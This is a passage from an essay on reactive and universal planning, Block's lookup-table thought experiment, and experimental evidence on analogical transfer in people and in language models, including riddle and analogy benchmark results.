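Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument would also prove vision impossible, because the circuit needed for an arbitrary function of a picture grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision is possible because pictures have structure. Many combinations of pixels never occur, and a program can sort the rest into categories with little computation.

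Structure can make a plan much smaller. For example, if a car has 40 obstacle sensors and should stop whenever any of them detects something, 39 gates are enough, each of which combines two signals into one. A typical plan for 40 observations needs 15 billion gates.

Chapman's other reply was that an agent can keep state, a stored record of something it has already seen or done. A universal plan in Ginsberg's sense always gives the same action for the same readings. An agent with state can look at one part of a scene, remember where it was looking, and move on. Chapman cited John Tsotsos's result that a small amount of state can reduce the circuitry for vision from exponential in the number of pixels to linear.

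To demonstrate this, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead in a day. It copies any stack of lettered blocks, including one that spells "fruitcake". It keeps track of a few places in the scene with movable markers and ignores everything else. To find the stack to copy, it puts a marker on any block, moves the marker down to the table and back up one block, then jumps it to the right until there are no more blocks in that direction. It reads the letter there and finds another block with the same letter. It moves any blocks on top of that one to the table, one at a time. Then it adds the block to the copy, moves its marker up one block in the original stack, and repeats until the marker is in empty space.

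Chapman showed Blockhead solving a problem with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ configurations, and reported that it acts correctly in all of them. The circuit that selects its actions has only 152 gates because it never represents most of the differences between configurations. Digging out a block, for example, doesn't require identifying the blocks on top of it.

The 152 gates don't include the visual part of the program, which does much of the processing. Chapman also let it read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation instead of from images. Ginsberg had already complained that an earlier solution to the fruitcake problem relied on sensors invented for the purpose, such as one that reported how much of the word was finished. That complaint applies less to Blockhead, because finding an object and moving a marker along are useful in many tasks. But Blockhead only shows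 that a small circuit is enough once something else has reduced the scene to the few facts the circuit needs.

Chapman accepted some criticisms of Pengi, an earlier program of the same design that he wrote with Philip Agre. It worked in only one domain, didn't improve with practice and couldn't detect certain kinds of novel situation. Chapman attributed these faults to the program, not the approach, and hoped that learning new skills from practice might fix them all.

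### Plans as stored answers

Schoppers (*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, 1989) defended universal plans on different grounds. He described them as caches of reactions for classes of situations. A cache is a store of answers that a computer keeps to avoid working them out again. Universal plans take up more space but reduce the average time needed to choose a response. Schoppers rejected both storing everything and working everything out, but argued for using more space than Ginsberg wanted.

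*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguishes pure reactive plans, which specify an action in every situation, from caching plans, which specify one only in some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. A system that uses a caching plan needs another way to choose actions in the situations the plan doesn't cover. A designer who accepts this is no longer trying to cover every case in advance, but deciding how much to store.

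Schoppers (1994) later objected, in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, that the count treats the sensors as independent, and recalculated the size of a plan from w, the number of situations that can really occur. On average, a plan should then grow as w/log w, which is still far too fast, since N blocks give roughly N^N situations. Yet the universal plans that Schoppers built for blocks grew only as N³, so doubling the number of blocks made the plan about eight times as large.

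The saving came from variables. A rule about "any block x that is on top of the one you need" replaces a separate rule for every block. Schoppers derived a general formula in which the expected size is w/log w raised to the power

1 / log_p(p + (b − 1)v),

where p is the number of conditions an action requires, v is how many of those introduce a new variable, and b is the number of objects each variable could stand for. Suppose an action has four conditions, one of which introduces a variable that could stand for any of 13 objects. Then p + (b − 1)v = 4 + 12 = 16. The logarithm of 16 to base 4 is 2, so the power is ½, and a plan that would have needed a trillion entries needs about a million. Without variables v is zero, the power is 1 and nothing is saved.

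### A theorem about small, fast plans

Schoppers's formula describes expected sizes, and Ginsberg's count describes the average over all possible plans. Neither rules out that every planning problem worth solving has a compact universal plan. In their 1996 paper *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Bäckström proved that some families of problems almost certainly have no compact universal plan.

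Ideally, a plan would be small, fast and complete. It is small if its size grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is fast if it chooses each action in polynomial time, and complete if it eventually reaches the goal from every situation where the goal is reachable. There is a theorem that no plan has all three properties for certain specially constructed problems, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

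The polynomial hierarchy is a series of ever-larger classes of problems. The lowest levels include P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP, the problems for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Higher levels add more alternations of "there is" and "for every", as in "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a winning answer". If the hierarchy collapsed, the levels above a certain point would add nothing. Theorists widely believe it doesn't collapse, but nobody has proved it.

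The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a planning problem. The puzzle has n switches and a list of conditions that each mention at most three of them, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies the whole list. In Jonsson and Bäckström's planning problem, an agent can set each switch once, and can tick off a condition when one of the switches satisfies it. The goal is to have every possible condition ticked, and there are at most 8n³ of them. Conditions that aren't in the puzzle start out ticked.

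The actions and the goal are therefore the same for every puzzle with n switches, and only the starting situation differs. A complete universal plan would solve all those puzzles in at most 8n³ + 2n steps each. If there were a small, fast plan for every n, there would be small, fast circuits for every problem in NP. Karp and Lipton proved in 1982 that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level.

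The theorem applies wherever the plan comes from, even if no computer could have produced the plan, so it covers plans that engineers write and plans that a machine learns from data. Allowing variables in the plan doesn't avoid the result. The theorem holds even for fairly simple problems, in which no action ever undoes anything and each action has at most two preconditions.

The theorem also limits reasoning at run time, because a small program that reasons quickly before each action is itself a small, fast plan and fails on the same problems. The same limit applies to people who have to act quickly. Jonsson and Bäckström proved that giving up either the size or the speed requirement makes a complete plan easy to construct. If size doesn't matter, a decision tree can store an action for every situation and find the right one after checking each fact once. If time doesn't matter, a short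 program can work out a shortest route to the goal before every move and take its first step.

Jonsson and Bäckström warned against reading their result too negatively. If a computer can find shortest plans for a problem in polynomial time, that problem has a small, fast and complete universal plan. They expected other useful classes of problem to have one too.

The theorem's condition still stands after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow discussed that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), solves 3-SAT in a time that grows more slowly than any exponential but can still grow faster than any polynomial. For example, 2^√n grows more slowly than an exponential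 in n, yet for n = 10,000 it is about 10³⁰, while n³ is only 10¹². A collapse would follow from polynomial-sized circuits for 3-SAT, which a method that is merely faster than exponential doesn't provide. P versus NP also remains open. A faster method for 3-SAT mainly helps an agent that has time to work on the problem during operation.

### Which cases to prepare for

If designers can't store everything, they have to choose which cases to prepare for and which decisions to leave until later. *Planning for Contingencies* (Pryor and Collins, 1996) describes a program called Cassandra that builds plans with branches, such as "try taking Western Avenue, but if it's blocked use Ashland".

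Cassandra postpones a decision when the information needed to make it is missing at planning time. It adds an explicit decision step to the plan and makes getting that information a separate goal. For example, a driver who will have to choose between Western and Ashland must learn about the traffic before passing the last turn for Ashland. The planner has to schedule that check and make sure it doesn't interfere with the rest of the journey.

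A plan that covers every case also has to rule out responses in the cases where they would do harm. In one of Pryor and Collins's examples, the goal is to have a coin lying heads up, and the plan begins by tossing it. If the coin lands tails up, the agent should turn it over. Turning it over after it lands heads up would defeat the goal, so their planner, Cassandra, marks that step as forbidden in that branch.

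In Cassandra, a contingency is one combination of outcomes from all the uncertain events that matter to the plan. Ten uncertain events with two outcomes each give 1,024 combinations, and 40 give over a trillion, the same number as in Ginsberg's count. The program reduces the number by leaving out events that don't affect its goals, and one branch can cover many combinations. Even so, Pryor and Collins reported that the program was too slow for practical use.

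Cassandra prepares for every known outcome that affects its goals, however unlikely, and doesn't use probabilities. Pryor and Collins did not address how to decide whether an outcome is worth preparing for, but they did explain what the decision depends on. Relying on a forecast of sunshine may be fine if the forecast is usually right or if getting wet doesn't matter, but someone who left the umbrella at home can't use it when the rain starts. If the penalty is 1 point for carrying an umbrella and 20 for getting soaked, the umbrella is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is above 5%. An agent has to prepare for failures it couldn't recover from later, but it can deal with many others when they happen.

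All of this assumes that someone has listed the uncertain events and their possible outcomes, as Cassandra's designers had to, and that only the agent's own actions change anything during the plan. If power cuts are not on the list, the plan will have no branch for dead traffic signals, and calculating costs and probabilities will not add one.

### A conversation from a table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a complete table of conversations to ask whether behaviour is enough for intelligence. He considered the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, only finitely many conversations can be typed, so a large, very well-funded team could in principle list every one in which the machine's side makes sense. The team might base the machine's replies on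 what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next sentence. After the judge replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine would answer sensibly whatever the judge typed. Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer would already have thought of any clever remark it made.

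Block compared a system with a stored response for every case to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His play looks brilliant, but all of it comes from his opponents. For Block, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

The table would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). Block considered an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. A tree that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say would need fewer entries, about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ if the judge types half the sentences.

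Block didn't think this mattered, because a definition of intelligence fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. He also suggested ways to shrink the table, such as restricting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English or adding a few conversational tricks. But he admitted that these only postpone the combinatorial explosion, since the point of the machine is "to substitute memory for intelligence".

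Some AI researchers would make avoiding the combinatorial explosion part of the definition of intelligence. Block quotes Newell and Simon's view that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential growth of search. He replied that human minds, too, may only postpone this growth for long enough to get by. That is a fair defence of his philosophical claim, but it doesn't help an engineer, because a table that covers every case can't postpone the growth for long enough.

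*Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) argues that Block's argument is unsound. According to the paper, the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence, not its inner processes, so the example supports a version of behaviourism. Block himself considered one way its behaviour could reveal this. If the judge asks about the latest events in the Middle East, a table recorded last year has no informed answer. Block replied that an intelligent person may know nothing of current events, and that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who had been cut off for 25 years, or keep updating the table. The Crusoe reply does not work for a car or a weapon, which has to deal with whatever is in front of it.

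In *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque took up a related thought experiment, John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a book of instructions. Searle concluded that producing the right behaviour doesn't require understanding. Levesque considered a simpler room, where the required behaviour is easier to specify exactly, and argued that even there nothing could produce that behaviour without the appropriate mental qualities.

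Suppose someone who can't add sits in a room, receives lists of 20 numbers with up to ten digits each, and has to return the totals. A book with an entry for every list would need (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries, so no such book could exist. A book that fits in the room would have to give a method, such as a table of the 100 sums of two single digits and instructions for carrying. Somebody who learned that book by heart and followed it correctly would know how to add, so the thought experiment seems to separate behaviour from ability only if we ignore the size of the book.

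This doesn't refute Block, who needed only a logically possible machine. But if a real machine correctly adds any such list it receives, a complete table can't explain how. A table can explain success on narrower tasks, and engineers have used lookup tables in aircraft.

### What the table would have to know

A complete table with the right entries would perform exactly as well as a reasoner that chose the same actions. So the fact that a prepared system only looks things up doesn't count against its performance. But nobody can build such a table for an open task, and its size is only one of the reasons.

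A machine has a limited number of sensors with limited precision, so it can receive only finitely many different readings in a given time. Block used this point to extend his argument from conversation to a robot that acts in the world. In that sense, a table can cover everything, even in an open-ended task. A car with 40 yes/no sensors that meets a landslide or a parade still gets one of about 1.1 trillion possible readings.

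Ginsberg's other assumption, that the readings determine the right action, fails when the same readings require different actions. The junction in Leeds looks much like the one in California but has a different rule. The judge's question about the Middle East is the same string of letters each year but needs a different answer. The designers can list the readings, but even with faster computers or larger memories, they can't know what each will mean once the world has changed. A reasoner with the same sensors has the same problem, although it may be able to look again, ask someone or notice that its usual action isn't working.

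For tasks that are closed but very large, structure can make a plan small enough to store by replacing separate answers with general rules. Line 3 of the block-stacking list, "if the gripper holds any block, put it on the table", works even for a block added after the program was written. The method for carrying digits works for lists of numbers that nobody has ever added. Designers who try to cover a large task without general rules will find that they need some to make the plan fit. The escape clause is therefore less of an alternative to generalization than it appeared, because covering enough cases partly means building generalization in.

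General rules also make mistakes that are harder to notice. The car with 40 obstacle sensors stops if any of them detects something. Suppose sensor 17 also responds to steam from a manhole. The rule is then wrong only when there is steam and no real obstacle, which is one entry in 1.1 trillion, but a car that passes that manhole every winter morning will stop needlessly each time. In a written-out table, an engineer could correct that entry alone, if anyone could find it. With the 39 gates, the engineer has to add an exception, which may be wrong when a child is standing in the steam.

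A program that has a general rule for one task also can't necessarily carry it over to another. Blockhead could copy a stack that spelled a word Chapman had never thought of, but it would have needed a new circuit to lay the same letters out in a row.

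## Experiments on transfer in people

A person who has learned to copy a stack of lettered blocks can lay the same letters out in a row without learning anything new. Premise 1 is the broader claim that people also carry methods between problems that look nothing alike. In experiments, most people can do this, but usually only after someone tells them that an earlier problem is relevant.

### The fortress and the tumour

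Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students at the University of Michigan a medical problem. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. One good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at the same time, so that they add up only where they meet. People rarely think of it. When the psychologist Karl Duncker used the problem decades earlier, 2 of his 42 subjects found this answer, and both needed prompting.

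Some of the students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined so that a small group can pass and a large force would set off the explosives. The general splits his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive at the same time.

In the first experiment, ten students were told to use the story as a hint and could reread it. All ten found the converging-rays solution, three of them after a reminder to look back at the story. None of the ten students without a story found it. The second experiment used printed booklets so that no experimenter could steer anyone. Of the 47 students who read the story, 76% solved the problem, compared with 8% of the 50 without a story. A third group read a version in which the general split up his army in the same way, but to put on a parade that the whole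 country could see. This purpose had nothing to do with overcoming a target, and 49% of the group solved the problem.

The fourth experiment tested whether people would think of the story by themselves. The students memorized the fortress story and two irrelevant ones for what they took to be a memory test, and then received the tumour problem. Twelve of them were told that one of the stories might give them a hint, and eleven of those solved it. Only three of the 15 who weren't told this solved it, and two of those three gave incomplete answers and said they hadn't considered using the stories. Forgetting can't explain the difference, because both groups had recalled about three quarters of the fortress story.

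A result of 3 out of 15 people is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 48%. In the last experiment, which dropped the irrelevant stories, 43% of 37 students solved the problem before the hint and 76% had solved it by the end. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, also found a significant benefit from the hint.

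To use an old solution, a person must at least remember it at the right moment and work out how it applies. Most of the students who failed were stuck on remembering. As Gick and Holyoak recognized, the hint made that step unusually easy, because students could try each of the three stories. Someone at a dark junction would have to search through everything they remember.

Analogies also had drawbacks. In the second experiment, 28% of the students without a story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, but only 2% of those who had read about the attack did. In another experiment, 45 students had to invent the general's plan themselves. Ten of the 24 who proposed sending small groups one after another then proposed spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with three of the other 21. Spreading the treatment doesn't work, because the tumour and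 the healthy tissue still receive the same dose.

### Comparing two stories

A second story can help people notice the connection. *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983) tested whether extracting a general pattern, or schema, from concrete cases makes it easier to transfer. In one of the extra stories, a fire chief has a ring of people throw buckets of water on a blaze all at once. *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989) describes the results of that study: students who read two such stories and wrote down how the stories were alike solved the tumour problem more often than students who read one, with or without a hint.

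The 1983 experiments also found that a written statement of the principle helped people who had read two stories. FORRT's *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a successful 2023 replication of that finding. According to Needham and Begg (1991), people given only one story rarely transferred the principle without a hint, even if the experimenter stated it or drew a diagram.

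Catrambone and Holyoak then separated the effect of reading two stories from the effect of comparing them, and tested how long the benefit lasts. The last column of the table includes everyone who solved the problem before the hint.

| Preparation | Students | Solved without a hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One story (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) | 37 | 43% | 76% |
| Two stories, not compared | 19 | 16% | 74% |
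| Two stories, compared | 19 | 47% | 68% |
| Two compared, then 30 minutes on another task | 35 | 11% | 71% |
| Two compared, then a week's delay and a new room | 15 | 7% | 47% |

Comparing the stories made students about three times as likely to see the connection by themselves, but it didn't increase the number who could use it once someone had pointed it out. The benefit disappeared after half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire, measured against the roughly 10% of people who solve the problem without any story. Catrambone and Holyoak got some of it back, even after a week, by using three stories, asking detailed questions about them and rewording the tumour problem to bring out what it had in common with them. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way of promoting this kind of transfer. A teacher can arrange all these aids, but someone facing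 an unfamiliar situation won't have the problem helpfully reworded for them.

### How far is far?

*When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) proposes nine dimensions of transfer, which help explain why a questionnaire made so much difference. Three concern what a person transfers: whether it is a fixed procedure or a general principle; whether success means more speed, more accuracy or a new approach; and how much the person has to remember unaided. The other six describe the distance between the contexts of learning and use: field of knowledge, physical place, time elapsed, purpose (such as schoolwork or play), whether people work alone or together, and medium (such as writing or speech).

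The fortress and hospital problems come from distant fields of knowledge, but the original experiments kept them close on most other dimensions, since students met both on paper, in the same session, as tasks set by psychologists. Catrambone and Holyoak's week-long delay also separated the problems in time and place. A hint changes the task in another way, because people no longer have to remember the earlier problem unaided. A solution rate is therefore little evidence of far transfer without a description of what changed between the two problems.

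Psychologists have also questioned whether it is fair to test people on stories they had no reason to care about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a study by Trench and Minervino that instead used popular films the participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to argue for something in a situation that paralleled a film's plot. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film as an analogy, compared with 30% when it shared only the structure. People therefore do better with their own memories than with stories supplied by an experimenter, but they still find an analogy much more easily when the two cases look alike. Relying on surface resemblance is often good enough in ordinary life, because things that look alike often work in similar ways.

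Nearly all these experiments gave participants only one useful source. Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, gave 199 master's students two stories and two business problems. Each story fitted one problem and was useless for the other. The students often missed the right analogy but seldom used the wrong one. That caution is valuable where a wrong analogy could be dangerous, but a test that counts only successful transfers does not measure it.

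### Knowing the method and still getting stuck

People can also remember the right method, know that it applies and still fail to use it. In *Mathematical Problem Solving by Analogy*, Novick and Holyoak (1991) taught 75 students to solve a problem about buying plants for a garden and then gave them one about a marching band. The students had to find the number of band members, given that it was between 45 and 200, that rows of 12, 8 or 3 left one person over, and that rows of 5 left nobody over.

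The method from the garden problem starts with the lowest common multiple of 12, 8 and 3, which is 24. Adding the one leftover person to each multiple of 24 gives

25, 49, 73, 97, 121, 145, ...

Both 25 and 145 divide by 5, but 25 is too small for this band, so the answer is 145.

Without a hint, 19% of the students used this method successfully. The figure rose to 35% among students who were told that the garden problem would help. Also explaining how the plants corresponded to the musicians made almost no difference (37%), and several students in a pilot study complained that they had already worked that out. Telling students instead which numbers in the two problems matched raised the figure to 50%, and another 40% of that group got partway. Typical mistakes were to list multiples of 25 instead of 24, or to keep doubling, which gives 24, 48 and 96 but misses 72. In the pilot study, 9 of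 11 students who never applied the method successfully could still recite it at the end.

About 60% of the students solved the band problem whichever hint they got, because slower methods also work. The effect of the hints showed up instead in the students' working and in how long they took. Those who used the garden method took 6.2 minutes on average, while those who solved the problem another way took 8.8. In a second experiment, with 132 students and only seven minutes per problem, the group that knew which numbers matched also got more answers right. Accuracy may therefore reveal transfer only when students don't have time to use slower methods.

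In the second experiment, students' scores on a mathematics test modestly predicted how well they transferred the method (a correlation of 0.33), but their scores on a general test of verbal analogies did not reliably predict it.

### Training one skill to improve another

If a general ability to transfer existed and practice strengthened it, lessons in chess or music should help children with other subjects. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reviewed meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many experiments) of training in chess, music and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The average benefit for other skills was about 0.34 standard deviations for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working memory. A gain of 0.34 would move a child from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile.

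Even that is probably too generous, because effects were smaller in the better experiments. Many studies of chess compared children who had lessons with children who had nothing extra, so the novelty of the lessons or a keen teacher's attention could explain the difference. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, a 2019 review by Sala and colleagues of earlier meta-analyses, found that the far-transfer effect fell to zero after correcting for placebo effects and for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

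These results count against the idea that mental exercise in one field makes people better at everything. They are weaker evidence against premise 1, which is about carrying over particular heuristics, because the meta-analyses didn't measure anything that specific. A chess player whose arithmetic never improves may still have learned to ask what an opponent is threatening, and may ask the same question in a salary negotiation.

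### Experts under changed conditions

Expertise improves transfer in some ways. According to the encyclopedia, as people learn a field, they get better at recalling cases with the same structure as the problem at hand, perhaps because they learn the field's general patterns and technical terms. Yet several experiments have found experts surprisingly inflexible, and Kilov relies on them to argue that human skill is mostly a store of specialized responses.

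In a 1973 study, Chase and Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and had them rebuild it from memory. With positions from real games, a master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage largely disappeared. The master evidently remembered familiar groups of pieces rather than individual ones. But this was a test of memory, and someone who can't memorize a strange position at a glance may still be able to think about it.

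Sternberg and Frensch's experiments with bridge players come closer to problem solving. They had experts and novices play under arbitrary changes to the rules, and the better the players were, the harder they found it to adapt. Changing who leads the next trick disrupted the experts most, since it undermines the planning that good players do, whereas renaming the suits made little difference. Kilov cites a similar result for accountants, in which experts had more trouble applying a new tax law that replaced one they knew than novices did, who had no old habit to overcome.

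A familiar solution can also keep people from seeing a better one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, gave chess players positions with two ways to win, one well known and the other shorter but less familiar. Once experts had seen the familiar win, many missed the shorter one, and their performance fell to that of players about three standard deviations weaker. Kilov reports a study in which less experienced players avoided this mistake and experts didn't, but Bilalić and colleagues found that the strongest players were the least susceptible to it. Given these conflicting results, the bridge and tax studies aren't enough to conclude that experts generally become more rigid as they improve.

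None of these studies followed the experts long enough to show how they would play after a month under the new rules. An initial drop in performance is much more serious for a pilot with seconds to react than for an accountant with a week to read a new law.

### When people do transfer

The same experiments provide good evidence that people are flexible when someone tells them what to do. With a one-sentence hint, 92% of students solved the tumour problem, compared with 20% without it. The hint didn't explain the analogy or say which story to use. The monkeys that Krakauer and colleagues contrast with people would need long training to change their behaviour that much. People at work can usually ask a colleague or consult a manual, so a laboratory test without hints may underestimate how well they cope in practice.

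People sometimes find distant analogies without help, too. One student in Gick and Holyoak's experiments said he thought of the converging rays because he remembered an advertisement about expensive light bulbs, in which a company mended a broken filament without damaging the glass by aiming lasers at it from all sides. He had also read the fortress story, so it is unclear which one gave him the idea, but the advertisement was not part of the experiment.

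Scientists have made discoveries in a similar way. Holyoak's *Analogy* gives the example of Charles Darwin, who compared what happens in nature with the way farmers breed from their best plants and animals. Gick and Holyoak mention the planetary model of the atom and the picture of a gas as a collection of billiard balls. These cases show that people can transfer ideas between very different subjects, but not how often they do, since historians have little reason to record analogies that failed. Darwin also had years to work on his problem and other naturalists to criticize the result, whereas people spent minutes on the tumour problem.

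Gick and Holyoak tested whether people are more likely to use a clue if they are already stuck on the problem, as often happens in stories of discovery. They had 20 students work on the tumour problem for ten minutes before reading about the fortress. Without a hint, 35% then used the story, the same share as among students who read it first. But ten minutes is far less than the years Darwin spent, and a scientist who cares about a problem may notice clues that a student paid to take part in an experiment would miss.

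### Which people to compare a machine with

Premise 1 is true if it means that people can carry a method over to a very different problem. It is mostly false if it means that they usually do so without prompting. The choice of human baseline can therefore determine whether a machine appears to fall short.

The most useful comparison for a machine that acts alone in an open task is with the trained person who would otherwise do the job. That person should have the same information and time, and nobody should point out which past case is relevant. A driverless car should be compared with a competent driver who unexpectedly finds the traffic lights out, and a planning system with a staff officer working to the same deadline. The comparison should include experts' difficulties with changed rules and, if the job allows it, their ability to call someone for advice.

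A different claim is that machines lack something ordinary people have. For that claim, the right comparison is with average people who had no hint. This is a low standard on the tumour problem, which somewhere between 20% and 43% of them solve. But if the user's instructions point the machine to an earlier example, the machine has had a hint, and its score should be compared with the 76% to 92% success rate of students who also had one.

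Comparing machines with a scientific community is fair only for claims about discovery. In such a community, thousands of people pursue different analogies for years and discard most of them, so the matching test for machines would allow many attempts and include some way of checking the results. A single answer from one machine doesn't show what machines can discover, just as ten minutes of one student's work doesn't show what science can discover.

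## Experiments on transfer in language models

A language model may solve the tumour problem from memory, so researchers have tested premise 2 in other ways. They have altered familiar problems, asked models to find or use analogies, and trained models on one kind of problem before testing them on another.

### Riddles without the trick

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In the altered version of this one, the cowboy rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes after Sunday. The question is easier, but it still looks like a riddle.

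Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, and 100 adults answered six questions each. Any answer that made logical sense counted as correct. People got 50.5% of the riddles and 80.5% of the altered questions right. The models did better on the riddles, averaging 84.9% on them and 50.7% on the altered questions. The second column of figures shows how many of the 30 riddles each model could complete almost word for word from the first 40% of the text.

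| | Released | Riddles recited | Riddles solved | Altered questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2026 | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
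| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| People | | | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their wrong answers to the altered questions, the models had looked for a trick that wasn't there. Memorization partly explained these errors. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. The effect was moderate. If a model would otherwise get an altered question right half the time, reciting the original riddle one standard deviation better would lower its chance to about 43%.

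This is negative transfer. People are prone to it too, like the Californian in Leeds or the chess players who missed a shorter win. The riddle experiment couldn't show how often negative transfer happens to people who know the riddles, because only eight of the 600 human answers came from someone who already knew the riddle, and Fascendini and colleagues excluded those eight. They therefore compared models that remembered many of the riddles with people who mostly didn't know them.

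Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. It recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86% of the altered questions, more than people did. A model can therefore memorize a riddle and still solve the altered version, and the average of nine models is poor evidence for a claim about all of them.

Fascendini and colleagues argue that the other eight models fail to check whether a question contains a trick, even if looking for one is a good bet because questions that look like riddles usually are riddles. The human results support this argument. People read the same wording, which often ended by asking how this was possible, and looked for a trick in only 11.6% of the altered questions.

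The study's main limit is that no model wrote out extended reasoning before answering. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, whereas people had no time limit. A model that first wrote down the facts might notice that the cowboy left on a different day. The results therefore describe quick answers, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

### Analogies between two situations

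Older tests showed a model an example of a change and asked it to make the same change to something else. If abcd becomes abce, then ijkl should become ijkm. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that GPT-3 matched or beat students on most of their analogy tests. A year later, in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell set letter puzzles in shuffled alphabets, where the letter after d might be q. People still did well, but GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse. Some of the errors may have come from losing track of the unfamiliar order rather than from missing the analogy. All three models are now several generations old.

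In those puzzles, the experimenter supplies the analogy. Puranam and colleagues instead had GPT-4, a model from 2023, and 199 students choose between two stories when solving business problems. One story was about converging rays, and the other was about survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived. In 60 trials, GPT-4 solved the problems more often than the students did, but it was worse at matching stories to problems. It almost never missed a relevant story but often used an irrelevant one, while the students tended to miss relevant stories and rarely used irrelevant ones.

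Puranam and colleagues attribute GPT-4's mistakes to surface resemblance. In their example, a drone maker wants to charge customers by the flight hour. Rolls-Royce is a better model than razors and blades, since it charges for hours of jet engine use, keeps ownership of the engines and bears the operating risks. Razors and blades come to mind first because they too combine a durable product with repeat payments, but a razor company makes its money on the blades, whereas spare parts would be a cost for the drone maker.

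The experiment identified the analogy by requiring participants to say which story they had used. This is a weakness because both GPT-4 and the students could have solved a problem from general knowledge and then named a story just to answer the question.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied the internal activity of Llama-2-13B (2023), Gemma-7B (2024) and Qwen2.5-14B (2024) as the models completed analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to ...". They left out cases where the model couldn't identify who wrote the books, and cases where it could answer without seeing Austen's name. To find out what the activity at a given word represented, they copied it into another prompt that made the model describe it. The activity contained facts about the books and people whether or not the model answered correctly. The relation "author of"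 was usually present before right answers and often missing before wrong ones.

A missing relation explained only some of the failures. When the researchers replaced the first pair in a failed analogy with a pair from a successful one, the model's behaviour changed in at most 38.4% of cases. In the remaining cases, they altered the internal activity at words that link the two pairs, such as "as", which corrected at most 38.1% of them. Even at those maximum rates, about 38% of all the failures would remain after both changes.

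Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who they say find it hard to identify a relation but fairly easy to apply it. That is plausible for a relation like the one between books and authors, but less true of the students who could recite the method from the garden problem and still couldn't apply it to the marching band problem.

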